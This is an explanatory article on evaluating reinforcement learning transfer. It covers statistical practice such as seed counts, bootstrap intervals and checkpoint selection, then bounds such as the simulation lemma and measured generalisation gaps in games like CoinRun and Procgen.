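To test how much conclusions in the field depended on luck, Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games in a benchmark. They then repeatedly drew small subsets of the runs to imitate a typical paper, which at the time used three to ten runs. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that it would have taken 50 to 100 runs to estimate it precisely. It was also biased. For one algorithm, the expected median with five runs differed from the expected median with 100 by more than a third of the algorithm's average improvement over a rival.

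"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean over the mean or the median. The researcher pools the normalised scores of all runs on all games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single outlier can't dominate this average, as it can an ordinary mean. The interquartile mean also uses more of the data than the median does, so its confidence intervals are much narrower.

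A stratified bootstrap can provide a 95% confidence interval for the interquartile mean across games. For each game separately, it draws N runs at random with replacement from the N available, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the interquartile mean of the combined sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. To apply the method to a gap, one should draw whole seeds, keeping each seed's source and target scores together.

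With one pair of environments and five seeds, the bootstrap has only five differences to resample. For the differences above, it gives a 95% interval for the mean of about 22 to 40, a third narrower than the t-interval from the same data. The extra precision isn't real, because the bootstrap treats the five observed values as if they were the whole population. Agarwal and colleagues give the same reason for pooling games. In their tests, the pooled intervals were reliable with ten runs per game but too narrow with three. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default for most comparisons and the t-interval where the data fit its assumptions, which can't be checked with only five values.

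Trimming can also discard results that matter for transfer. The interquartile mean of the five differences is 29, close to the ordinary mean, but it leaves out seed 3, the agent that lost half its return. That result may be the most important one in the table for someone who intends to deploy one of these agents.

Later work suggests that such failures are common. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting distributions were compatible with a normal curve, and some had two peaks. On a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the PPO runs failed, yet all of these failures fell more than one standard deviation from the mean. At that failure rate, there is a 17% chance that five runs include no failures. Tanaka and Mahmood also point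 out that a confidence interval shrinks towards zero as runs are added, while the spread between policies stays the same. They therefore recommend showing every run and reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

### How many seeds?

The number of seeds needed depends on the experiment. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on each of eight environments to measure how much each extra seed narrowed the interval. On average, the interval's width fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and more slowly after that. The paper used ten seeds, which gave a width of about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. On two tasks, three runs happened to agree closely and gave a narrower interval than all 20 did, so a narrow interval from three seeds can be due to chance.

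A researcher can also work backwards from the effect she wants to detect. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises running a pilot of perhaps ten seeds, measuring the standard deviation s of the difference within each seed, and choosing the smallest difference Δ that would matter. For an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the usual 5% level, the standard approximation is

K ≈ (2.8 × s / Δ)².

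With s = 11.3, detecting a true gap of 10 takes about 10 seeds and detecting a gap of 5 takes about 40, because halving the gap quadruples the number of seeds required. The exact numbers are slightly higher, since the formula assumes that s is known.

Many experiments with language models fall far short of this. The main results of *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), on agents that shop online and do household tasks in a text world, come from one seed per combination of method, environment and model. Some additional experiments use two seeds. The paper describes each result as a single observed training trajectory. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a one-seed result "an anecdote".

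In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a reward scheme for making a simulated humanoid walk more smoothly. In their main training run, it reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. In three further runs, the average reduction was 7.2%, with a p-value of 0.45, so the data are compatible with no effect. The main run continued from policies that had already trained for 10 million steps, while the later runs began from scratch, so luck with the seed may not explain the whole difference between the results. Fu and colleagues report both figures in their abstract and advise readers to treat the larger one as a single-run result. They compared two methods in one environment, but a gap between environments estimated from one run deserves the same caution.

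### Testing a whole transfer matrix

A transfer matrix for five environments has 25 cells. Five cells hold native returns, and the other 20 each pair a source with a different target. If no pair had a real gap and the researcher ran independent tests on all 20 at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, requiring a p-value below 0.0025 for each pair. This is hard to meet with few seeds. With five seeds, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to about 6.8, and the interval in the worked example widens from 16 to 44 to about −4 to 64. Because this interval includes zero, a drop of a third in average return would no longer count as established. With ten seeds and the same spread, the corrected interval is about 15 to 45.

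A milder option controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the gaps the researcher declares real. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, she finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the 20 p-values is at most 0.05 × k/20, and declares the gaps with the k smallest p-values real. This suits a survey of many environments, where one false entry does little harm. If an engineer cares about one particular pair, she should name it before the experiment and test it alone.

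In the PhySA experiments, when the smoothness gain did not appear on a different robot, Fu and colleagues tried 38 settings of the training parameters. The best one gave a reduction of 4.8% with a p-value of 0.04. If no setting had any effect, 38 tests would still produce about two results significant at the 5% level on average, and they count the outcome as non-significant.

The cells of a matrix are also not independent, because all the entries in a row come from the same trained policies. With five environments and five seeds each, 125 scores come from only 25 training runs. One unusual seed can raise or lower a whole row. A bootstrap should therefore resample seeds and keep each seed's scores across all the test environments together.

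### Choosing the checkpoint

A training program usually saves many snapshots of the policy, called checkpoints, and someone has to choose which one to test. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that many implementations return the final policy, while several software libraries look for the best one during training, sometimes by reusing training scores.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest source score and then reporting that same score as the source return inflates the estimated gap. If 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested for 100 episodes, their measured success rates will have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest will be about 59% on average. The target score comes from fresh episodes, so the selection doesn't inflate it, and the estimated gap is about nine points too large.

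*BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of humanoid robots doing household tasks, compared each run's best checkpoint with the average of its last five. The best checkpoint scored 5.5 to 13.6 points higher on average, depending on the method. Part of the difference is real, since some policies get worse late in training. On one task, closing a dishwasher, the success rate fell from an average peak of 97% to 27%. The benchmark reports the average of the last five checkpoints because that rule is fixed in advance.

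Scoring algorithms by different rules can also reverse their ranking. The published comparison put CURL, an Atari algorithm, ahead of an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER by CURL's rule, which involved taking a maximum, DER scored far above CURL's published figures.

Choosing by the target score has the opposite effect on the gap, because it inflates the target return and makes transfer look better. It also leaks information about the target into the choice of policy, so the test is no longer truly zero-shot, even though no weights changed. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) estimates the inflation for language models trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new methods, compared with stopping all of them at the same point in training. Several differences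 of less than a point changed sign.

The same problem arises when a researcher trains several seeds and reports only the best. In the five-seed example, seed 3 has the highest source return and a gap of 47, while seed 2 has the highest target return and a gap of 16. Neither is a fair estimate of the average gap, which is 30.

The remedy is to select on one set of source episodes or levels, keep that choice fixed, and then measure both returns on new ones. *Credit Where It Matters* does this by choosing checkpoints on validation tasks and using the benchmark only for the final results. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that evaluating a checkpoint on the same questions used to select it can overstate the benefit of selection. Its experiments did not involve reinforcement learning, and they left unclear whether the selected checkpoint was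 better than the last one.

### Simulation optimisation bias

Training is itself a form of selection, from a vast number of possible policies instead of 20 checkpoints. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to explain why simulated returns are too optimistic. Suppose an engineer doesn't know the exact masses and frictions of a robot, so she draws n versions of the simulator, with contexts ξ₁ to ξₙ, and trains a policy with parameters θ on all of them. Training maximises the average over the sample,

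Ĵₙ(θ) = [J(θ, ξ₁) + … + J(θ, ξₙ)] / n,

whereas she really wants to maximise J(θ), the average over all possible contexts. The simulation optimisation bias is the expected best score on the sample minus the best achievable true score, and it is never negative:

𝔼[max_θ Ĵₙ(θ)] − max_θ J(θ) ≥ 0.

On any sample, the best policy for that sample scores at least as well as any policy fixed beforehand, including the truly optimal one. The optimal policy's average score over many samples is its true score, so the average of the sample maxima can't be lower than that true score.

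For example, suppose there are two equally likely contexts and two policies. The first policy earns 10 in the first context and 0 in the second, and the second policy does the reverse, so each averages 5. With a single sampled context, training picks the policy that earns 10 there, and the bias is 10 − 5 = 5. With two samples, both are the same context half the time, which gives a best score of 10, and they differ half the time, which gives a best score of 5. The expected best score is therefore 7.5, and the bias falls to 2.5. Muratore and colleagues prove that more samples never increase the bias.

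The inequality also gives a lower limit for the gap. If a policy is optimal on its n training simulators, its expected return on them minus its expected return over all contexts equals the bias plus the policy's expected shortfall from the best possible return over all contexts. That shortfall can't be negative, so the expected gap is at least as large as the bias. Here the target is no harder than the source on average, and the gap comes entirely from fitting the policy to a limited sample.

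A policy exploits a simulator's errors for the same reason. The optimiser receives only the simulated return, which can rise through either good control or faulty physics. If a simulator omits the delay in a motor, abrupt corrections may increase the simulated return but damage the real robot. The inequality covers only the error from sampling too few contexts. If the real robot lies outside the range of simulators the engineer sampled, the gap may be much larger, and drawing more samples from the same range will not remove it.

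Muratore and colleagues turned the idea into a rule for when to stop training. Their method trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators and several reference policies, each on a fresh set. It compares the candidate with each reference policy on that policy's simulators, using identical starting states and sensor noise. A bootstrap gives an upper limit on how much worse the candidate performs than the references, and training continues with more simulators until that limit is low enough. On two real balancing machines, policies trained on a single simulator failed in all but two trials on one machine and in every trial on the other, although they had solved the task in simulation. Policies trained on varied simulators transferred in most cases.

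### What must stay the same

A gap should reflect only the difference under study, so the experimenter has to hold the rest of the test fixed. Episode length is the simplest example. If a robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, and episodes last 1,000 steps in the source environment but 500 in the target, the gap is 500 even if the robot never falls in either. Termination rules also create a gap when one environment ends the episode as soon as the robot stumbles and the other lets it recover.

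Agents should choose actions the same way in both environments, since Keshari's Procgen agents scored very differently depending on whether they sampled their actions or always took the most probable one. Observation normalisation is easier to overlook. Many programs rescale each sensor reading using the mean and standard deviation seen so far. If those statistics keep updating in the target, the network receives a different input for the same physical state, so the policy is no longer frozen. A good policy may also score very poorly if the evaluation code fails to load them.

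Reward weights must also match, but identical weights don't guarantee an equivalent reward. Fu and colleagues found that a coarser timestep in the same physics simulator raised measured joint acceleration nearly fivefold, even though the policy made the same number of decisions per simulated second. A joint acceleration penalty with the same weight would therefore reduce the return far more at the coarser timestep.

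They found a worse mismatch when they trained agents on another robot, the Unitree G1. The original reward included a bonus for keeping the torso at least 1.1 metres above the ground, but the G1's torso is only 0.793 metres high when it stands, so the agent never received the bonus and lost 10 points at every step, however well it stood. Such an error would distort the native return in the target, and therefore the shortfall. Recording each part of the reward separately in both environments makes these mistakes easy to spot. Where the two tasks need different rules, the experimenter can report a shared measure, such as distance walked, alongside the return.

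### A recent evaluation design

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks. TD-MPC2 plans with a learned model of the environment. They trained each algorithm either on the standard physics or with mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length varied over one of four increasingly wide ranges. The narrowest range varied mass by 15% either way, and the widest varied it from half to 1.8 times its normal value.

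Every policy was tested on the same 30 environments, 15 close to the standard physics and 15 further away, regardless of its algorithm or training range. Each policy played ten episodes in each environment without further training. Using the same environments is a strength because no agent could score higher by being tested on easier ones.

Variation in training often helped, but it did not consistently favour any of the three algorithms, and more variation was not always better. On a task in which a robot finger spins an object, agents trained on the narrowest range did well even in the more distant environments, which lay outside that range. The two widest ranges covered those environments but did not consistently give better results. Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range makes learning harder and gives the agent less experience of each part of the range.

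The transfer results use only the best-performing run among the training seeds. This may match how an engineer trains several policies and deploys one. But the published spread shows how a single policy varies over 15 environments, so a reader can't tell how a newly trained agent would do. Choosing the best run also tends to favour algorithms whose runs differ most. In Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments, which used a different set-up, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile averaged 29% of the scale for PPO, 20% for SAC and 18% for TD-MPC2. Comparing average runs might therefore change the finding that no algorithm has a consistent advantage.

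## Can the difference between two environments predict the gap?

Measuring a gap requires running the policy in the target environment, which is risky if the target is a fragile robot and impossible if nobody has built it yet. An engineer would prefer to compare the two environments in advance and calculate how much return the policy will lose. Some theorems put an upper limit on this loss but don't predict its actual size, and measures of similarity between environments have a poor record of predicting it.

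### The simulation lemma

The basic theorem is called the simulation lemma. It concerns one fixed policy π in two environments, A and B, that have the same states, actions, starting states and discount factor γ. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on how agents should explore. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it as follows for rewards between 0 and 1:

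|J_A(π) − J_B(π)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

ε_R is the largest difference in expected reward between the two environments in any state. ε_T is the largest difference in transition probabilities. To find it, take a state, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities of each possible next state, and repeat for every state to find the largest total. For example, if a robot falls with probability 0 in A and 0.05 in B, it stays upright with probability 1 in A and 0.95 in B, so the total is 0.1. Only half of that, 0.05, is probability that has moved from one outcome to another, which is why the formula divides ε_T by 2.

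The proof adds up errors one step at a time. Let Δ be the largest difference between the policy's expected returns in A and B from any starting state. In the first step, the rewards differ by at most ε_R. The transition then sends at most ε_T/2 of the probability to a different state, which can cost at most the whole remaining return, γ/(1 − γ). The rest of the probability reaches the same state in both environments, where the later returns differ by at most Δ, discounted once. Therefore

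Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, with γ = 0.9. In A it never falls, so its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. In B it has a 0.05 chance of falling at each step and earns nothing after a fall, so its return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9. The true gap is therefore about 3.1. With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.1, the lemma gives an upper limit on the gap of 0.9 × 0.1/(2 × 0.01) = 4.5.

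### A tighter limit

The limit is too high because the proof adds another 5% to the probability of a fall at every step, as if no robot had fallen yet. If 5 out of 100 robots fall at the first step, only 95 can fall at the second. Under the lemma, all 100 would have fallen after 20 steps, but about 36 would still be upright.

Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap. At least a share 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t remains after t steps. This leads to the limit

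|J_A(π) − J_B(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

For the walking robot, this limit is 10 − 6.9 = 3.1, which equals the true gap. The two values match because the robot's two environments are like the pair Lobel and Parr use to prove that no smaller limit could hold in every case.

The improvement matters most when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.99, the robot can earn at most 100, so the standard lemma's limit of 495 on the gap is useless to the engineer. The tight limit is 83.2, which is again the true gap. A 5% risk at each step can therefore remove most of a policy's return when γ is high enough.

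By the same result, if π_A is the best possible policy for A, its transfer shortfall in B is at most twice the limit on the gap. The factor of two arises because π_A's return can be higher in A than in B, and the return of B's best policy can be lower in A than in B, each by as much as the limit.

Even the tight limit describes only the worst case. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the flickering television has very different transitions from the real room, but every policy earns the same return in both. So a small difference between environments guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the difference is large.

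Comparing the best achievable returns doesn't predict the gap any better. Dann and colleagues point out that two environments can have the same optimal return but no good policies in common. Biedenkapp's toy problem is an extreme example of this.

### Why a symmetric limit cannot give the direction

Swapping A and B changes neither ε_R nor ε_T, so the limit is the same in both directions, but the gaps may be very different. Suppose the robot can now choose between walking fast, for 1 point per step, and walking slowly, for 0.8. The only risk is in B, where walking fast has the 0.05 chance of a fall. The robot learns to walk fast if trained in A and slowly if trained in B.

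| | Return in A | Return in B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy, trained in A | 10 | 6.9 |
| Slow policy, trained in B | 8 | 8 |

The gap is 3.1 from A to B and 0 from B to A, and its tight limit is 3.1 in both directions. The shortfall is 1.1 from A to B and 2 from B to A, and its limit is 6.2 in both directions. The direction with the larger gap therefore has the smaller shortfall.

An exact formula shows where direction comes in. For episodes of H steps, Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove that

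J_A(π) − J_B(π) = 𝔼[δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_H],

where the average is over episodes of π in B. Each δ compares one step under A's rules with the same step under B's rules, counting both the immediate reward and the return that π would go on to earn in A from the next state. One way to see why this works is to imagine an episode that follows B's rules for its first h steps and A's rules afterwards. Raising h from 0 to H turns A into B, and each increase changes a single step.

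With discounting, the fast policy loses 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 for each step it is upright in B. It is upright for 6.9 discounted steps, so it loses 3.1 in total. The standard lemma assumes 10 such steps, which gives 4.5. The slow policy never takes the action for which the two environments differ, so all its δs are zero. Direction therefore affects the gap through the policy and the states and actions it reaches. The formula is more useful for explaining a gap than for predicting one, because prediction requires knowing where the policy goes in B, and the obvious way to find out is to run it there.

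She could instead use existing data from B, but the data must cover the states and actions that the policies of interest visit. Dann and colleagues prove a limit that multiplies the average error on the data by a constant κ, chosen so that no policy of interest visits any state and action more than κ times as often as they appear in the data. If a policy visits a state and action that are missing from the data, no finite κ exists and the result gives no guarantee. A simulator that matches logs from a cautious old controller may therefore be very inaccurate for a new one that moves faster.

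### Finite samples and shifted environments

The limits so far compare exact averages, but a training score comes from a finite number of episodes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, split the difference between the training score and the expected test return into two parts:

training score − J_B(π) = [training score − J_A(π)] + [J_A(π) − J_B(π)].

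They call the first bracket the intrinsic error and the second, which is the source–target gap, the external error. If an agent averages 95 on its training episodes, 90 on fresh episodes in the source and 60 in the target, the intrinsic error is 5 and the external error is 30.

For a policy chosen in advance, the intrinsic error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. But training selects a policy because it did well on those episodes, the same selection effect that causes simulation optimisation bias. A valid limit on the error must therefore hold for every policy the agent could have learned. Wang and colleagues derive a limit that grows with √(m/n) for a policy with m parameters. They acknowledge that this limit can be extremely large for deep networks, so it doesn't explain why large networks generalise as well as they do.

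Whether a drop in return is intrinsic or external error depends on what counts as the source. Wang and colleagues classify the drop in Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments as mostly external error, because the training and test levels differ. But if the source is the whole distribution of levels, the training levels are a finite sample from it, and the same drop is intrinsic error.

To bound the external error, Wang and colleagues imagine drawing all the random numbers for an episode before it starts and using the same ones in both environments, so that the two episodes differ only because of the rules. They also assume that the transitions, policy and rewards are smooth, meaning that similar states lead to similar results. Suppose one step can multiply a small difference between two states by at most ν. After t steps, a difference of ζ in the starting state grows to at most ζν^t, while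 a difference of ζ in every transition accumulates to at most ζ(1 + ν + … + ν^(t−1)). With ν = 1.1 and ζ = 0.01, these bounds are about 1.2 and 11.6 after 50 steps.

Wang and colleagues say that the limit for shifted transitions is the larger one whenever ν is above 1, but their formulas support this only when episodes are long enough and ν is below 2. In their simulation, however, shifted transitions produced far larger gaps. They trained policies in an artificial system with 128-step episodes and increased the size of the shift from 1 to 1,000. The gap stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 when the shift affected the starting state, but rose from 11 to 73,300 when it affected the transitions.

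ν depends on the policy as well as the environment, because a policy that reacts sharply to small changes in state makes differences grow faster. Two policies can therefore have different limits for the same pair of environments, which a single distance between the environments would hide.

### Policies that act on images

A robot that sees through a camera can fail even if the physics hasn't changed. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to policies that first pass the image through an encoder, a network that turns it into a list of numbers called a representation. The test environment may change colours or backgrounds but not the robot's body. Their limit on the gap has one term for the change in starting state, one for the change in transitions, and a third for the change in representation:

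L × ϱ × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ).

Here ϱ is the largest change that the new background or colour causes in the representation of any state, L measures how strongly such a change affects the action and, through it, the reward, and T + 1 is the length of the episode. Lyu and colleagues argue for working on ϱ, since an algorithm's designer can't control the physics or the starting state.

The third term probably understates the damage because its proof compares the rewards of the two sets of actions along the same sequence of states. In a real test, a wrong action also changes the next state, so representation errors can build up just as transition errors do.

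To test the theory, Lyu and colleagues trained six algorithms on simulated control tasks with plain backgrounds. They then took recorded episodes, changed the colours or put moving videos behind the robot, and measured how much each agent's representations and actions changed. DrQ, which often generalises badly, generally showed the largest changes. SODA, SVEA and PIE-G, which generalise better, showed small changes on most tasks.

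There were exceptions on a task in which a simulated walker has to stand up. In the hardest colour and video tests, DrQ's representations changed less than those of SVEA and PIE-G, but its actions changed more. Lyu and colleagues explain that DrQ's policy reacts more sharply to its representation. They conclude that the change in actions is probably the better measure for comparing algorithms, partly because different encoders use different scales. The experiment supports ranking algorithms but doesn't show that anyone can calculate the size of a gap, since they never computed the full limit.

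### Measures of similarity

The theorems above apply only when both environments have the same states, or at least states that can be subtracted from each other. Researchers have also looked for a general measure of how alike two environments are. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides such measures into model-based ones, which compare transitions and rewards, and performance-based ones, which compare the agents' policies or how much one task helps with another. A measure that includes the benefit of transfer can't predict that benefit in advance, because computing it requires carrying out the transfer.

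The best-known model-based measure is the bisimulation metric. It gives a distance between two states, here s in A and t in B, by comparing what each action does in them:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ |R_A(s, a) − R_B(t, a)| + γK(P_A(s, a), P_B(t, a)) ].

K is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Since d appears on both sides of the formula, a program starts with all distances at zero and applies the formula repeatedly until the distances stop changing. The optimal returns from two states differ by at most the distance between the states.

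For the walking robot, the distance between "upright in A" and "upright in B" is 3.1 in both directions, and it comes from the fast action. *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) proves that the metric is symmetric for any two environments and derives tighter limits on the loss from transferring a policy than the standard metric gives. Symmetry is convenient for proofs, but it means that we can't tell from the metric alone which direction transfers better.

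The metric also exaggerates differences, because it uses the action on which two states differ most and compares only actions with the same name. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) describes two states with the same optimal value, 10K, in which the best action is called *a* in one and *b* in the other. The distance between them is also 10K. A "lax" version of the metric, which can match *a* with *b*, gives a distance of 0.

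*ExTra* (2019) explains how Castro and Precup used the lax metric to transfer policies. For each target state, their method finds the source state whose best action has the highest guaranteed value in the target, and copies that action. But Castro and Precup showed in 2010 that the metric's pessimism led to poor transfer. *MICo* (2021) adds that the metric takes a lot of computation, that sample-based estimates of it are generally biased, and that even the exact distance may have little to do with how a particular policy behaves.

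One response is the "on-policy" version in the 2019 paper on scalable methods, which compares states only under the actions a given policy would take. For the walking robot, this gives a distance of 3.1 for the fast policy and 0 for the slow one, which are the correct gaps. Another approach is to learn the comparison from data. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains an agent to represent each task as a list of numbers and uses the distance between two lists in an upper bound on how much a policy loses when transferred.

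### A test on 29 robot bodies

Engineers often choose a source because it resembles the target. *FAST* (2025), which describes a method for reusing knowledge from earlier tasks, gives the usual reason: knowledge from a dissimilar task may interfere with learning the new one. *Neither Morphological Similarity nor Data Diversity Governs Policy Transfer Across Robot Bodies* (July 2026) tested this assumption on 29 simulated robots (14 fixed arms, 7 four-legged robots, and 8 humanoids or other two-legged robots).

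The study described each robot's body with 13 numbers, such as its mass, number of joints and maximum joint speed, and defined the distance between two robots as the distance between these descriptions. For each of the 812 ordered pairs of different robots, it took a policy trained on the source robot, froze its central layers, and trained new input and output layers on 30 demonstrations from the target robot. It compared this policy's success rate over 50 episodes with that of a network of the same design trained from scratch on the same demonstrations. This was neither reinforcement learning nor zero-shot transfer, because the policies learned by imitation and the transferred ones were partly trained on the target robot's demonstrations.

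Distance barely predicted the benefit of transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.04 (95% interval about −0.03 to 0.11). But there was very little benefit to predict. Transferred policies succeeded 35.4% of the time and policies trained from scratch 34.6%, and the median benefit was exactly zero. For a given target, results with the 28 different sources varied less than chance alone would suggest. This comparison may miss small differences between sources, because every policy faced the same 50 episodes, which makes chance variation smaller than the comparison assumes.

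In a smaller experiment with 42 pairs, a predictor that used only properties of the target had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the benefit, compared with 0.28 for one that used the differences between the two bodies. The sample was too small to establish that the differences were the worse predictor, but they showed no advantage.

Another experiment trained a policy on 28 robots and transferred it to the one left out. Predictions of the gain from transfer based on all 13 features of the new robot reached a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.83 for predictions based only on whether the robot was an arm. Arms succeeded only about 12% of the time when trained from scratch and had much to gain, whereas legged robots already succeeded about 62% of the time and gained almost nothing. Among the arms alone, the features had no reliable predictive value.

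A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect, so the cross-embodiment study included a control that transferred policies among three arms using 5 demonstrations. Transfer to the same body raised success by 12.1 percentage points over training from scratch, and transfer to a different body raised it by 5.4. The difference was positive for all ten training seeds (p = 0.0006). The method can therefore detect a benefit from an identical body, although the source policy in that case had also trained on the same task, which may account for part of the advantage. The control also used far fewer demonstrations than the main experiment, and with so few, even transfer to a different body helped. Similarity might therefore matter more when target data are scarce, a condition that the 812 pairs did not test.

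Two further experiments were too small to show whether distance predicts the gap. On a walking task with four quadruped robots, more distant pairs seemed to transfer slightly better, with a correlation of 0.35, but the interval ran from −0.31 to 0.82. A policy designed to take the robot's body into account succeeded 12% of the time on arms it had never trained on, and distance did not reliably predict which of these arms it would succeed on.

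The study warns that reinforcement learning may behave differently. Its distance measure is also much cruder than those in the theorems, since two robots of similar mass and joint count can respond very differently to the same command. The results therefore don't contradict the simulation lemma, which compares transitions and rewards. They do show that a predictor of transfer has to outperform one that uses only the target.

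## How large are the gaps in games and simulated robots?

Theorems and similarity measures don't predict gaps well, so most of what is known about their size comes from running policies in both environments. The results range from almost no loss to the loss of nearly every success.

### New levels of one game

Cobbe and colleagues built the platform game CoinRun to measure generalisation. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, though a later variant moves the coin. The episode ends when the character reaches the coin, when it touches an obstacle and dies, or after 1,000 steps. The coin is the only reward and is always worth the same, so the average return is proportional to the share of levels the agent solves. Each level has a random difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects its length, height and number of obstacles.

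Cobbe and colleagues used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. They trained another agent on a new random level in every episode, about two million in total. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so an agent with 100 levels trained on each one for about 2.5 million steps. They ran the whole experiment five times with new training levels each time, so the spread between runs reflects the choice of levels as well as the training seed. Each score is an average over 10,000 episodes.

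The experiment compared a small three-layer network from early Atari research with a deeper one from a system called IMPALA. The scores below are percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Gap | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
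| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solve almost every training level but fail on a third of new ones. Increasing the number of training levels to 16,000 shrinks the small network's gap by 31 percentage points, but about 10 of those come from doing worse on the training levels. The deeper network's gap also shrinks, nearly all of it because the network does better on new levels, since its performance on training levels hardly drops.

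The last row shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. With unlimited levels, the training and test episodes come from the same distribution, so the true gap should be zero, yet the measured gaps are 0.8 and −0.2. A difference of a point or less in this table therefore means little. Cobbe and colleagues write that the deeper network did better on new levels for every size of training set, but with 100 levels the two networks are tied. The deeper network's advantage seems to appear only with some variety in the training levels.

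The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a second game, the agent has to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the cells around it. The gap was 24 points with 1,000 mazes and 12 with 16,000, and it fell to about one only with 64,000. In this game and the next, the agent used the deeper network with a memory added, because it has to remember where it has been.

The third game is a larger version of CoinRun with several coins, where an agent trained on unlimited levels scores about 16. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 in training and 2.2 on new levels. With 25,600 levels they scored 12.2 on both, so there was no gap, but they were still almost four points below the agent trained on unlimited levels. Training scores fell and then rose again as levels were added, whereas in supervised learning they usually only fall. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because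 a larger set contains more easy levels, where the agent can learn skills that help with hard ones.

Cobbe and colleagues also reduced CoinRun's gap while keeping the number of training levels at 500. They used several standard methods from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights and covering random patches of the screen. Making the agent act more randomly during training improved generalisation more than any of these. Combining three of the standard methods worked only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they address much the same weakness.

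### Procgen and its 200 levels

Procgen applied the same approach to 16 games. In its easy setting, which many later studies have used, agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. In the original experiments, agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in some games, so overfitting is expected with 200, as in the top two rows of the CoinRun table. The 200-level test is a good measure of how much an agent can learn from a few levels, but a large gap there doesn't show that the agent would fail to generalise if trained on more.

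In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Mediratta, You and colleagues used Procgen to study offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded play without acting in the game. They found that offline methods did worse than online training on both the training levels and new ones. Imitating the recorded actions worked better on new levels than the more elaborate offline algorithms. Recording play from more levels also helped, but recording more play from the same levels did not help in the same way. This agrees with the CoinRun results, where every agent had the same amount of experience and only its variety changed.

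Keshari's PPO agents still had clear gaps in Heist and StarPilot in 2026. Their gap in CoinRun was tiny, but they had learned little there, whereas the 2019 agents trained for at least ten times as long and solved nearly all of their training levels. The CoinRun gap can therefore be close to zero or above 30 percentage points, depending on the number of levels and the length of training. These figures reflect PPO, a common baseline from 2017, more than the best achievable results.

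### Changed physical parameters

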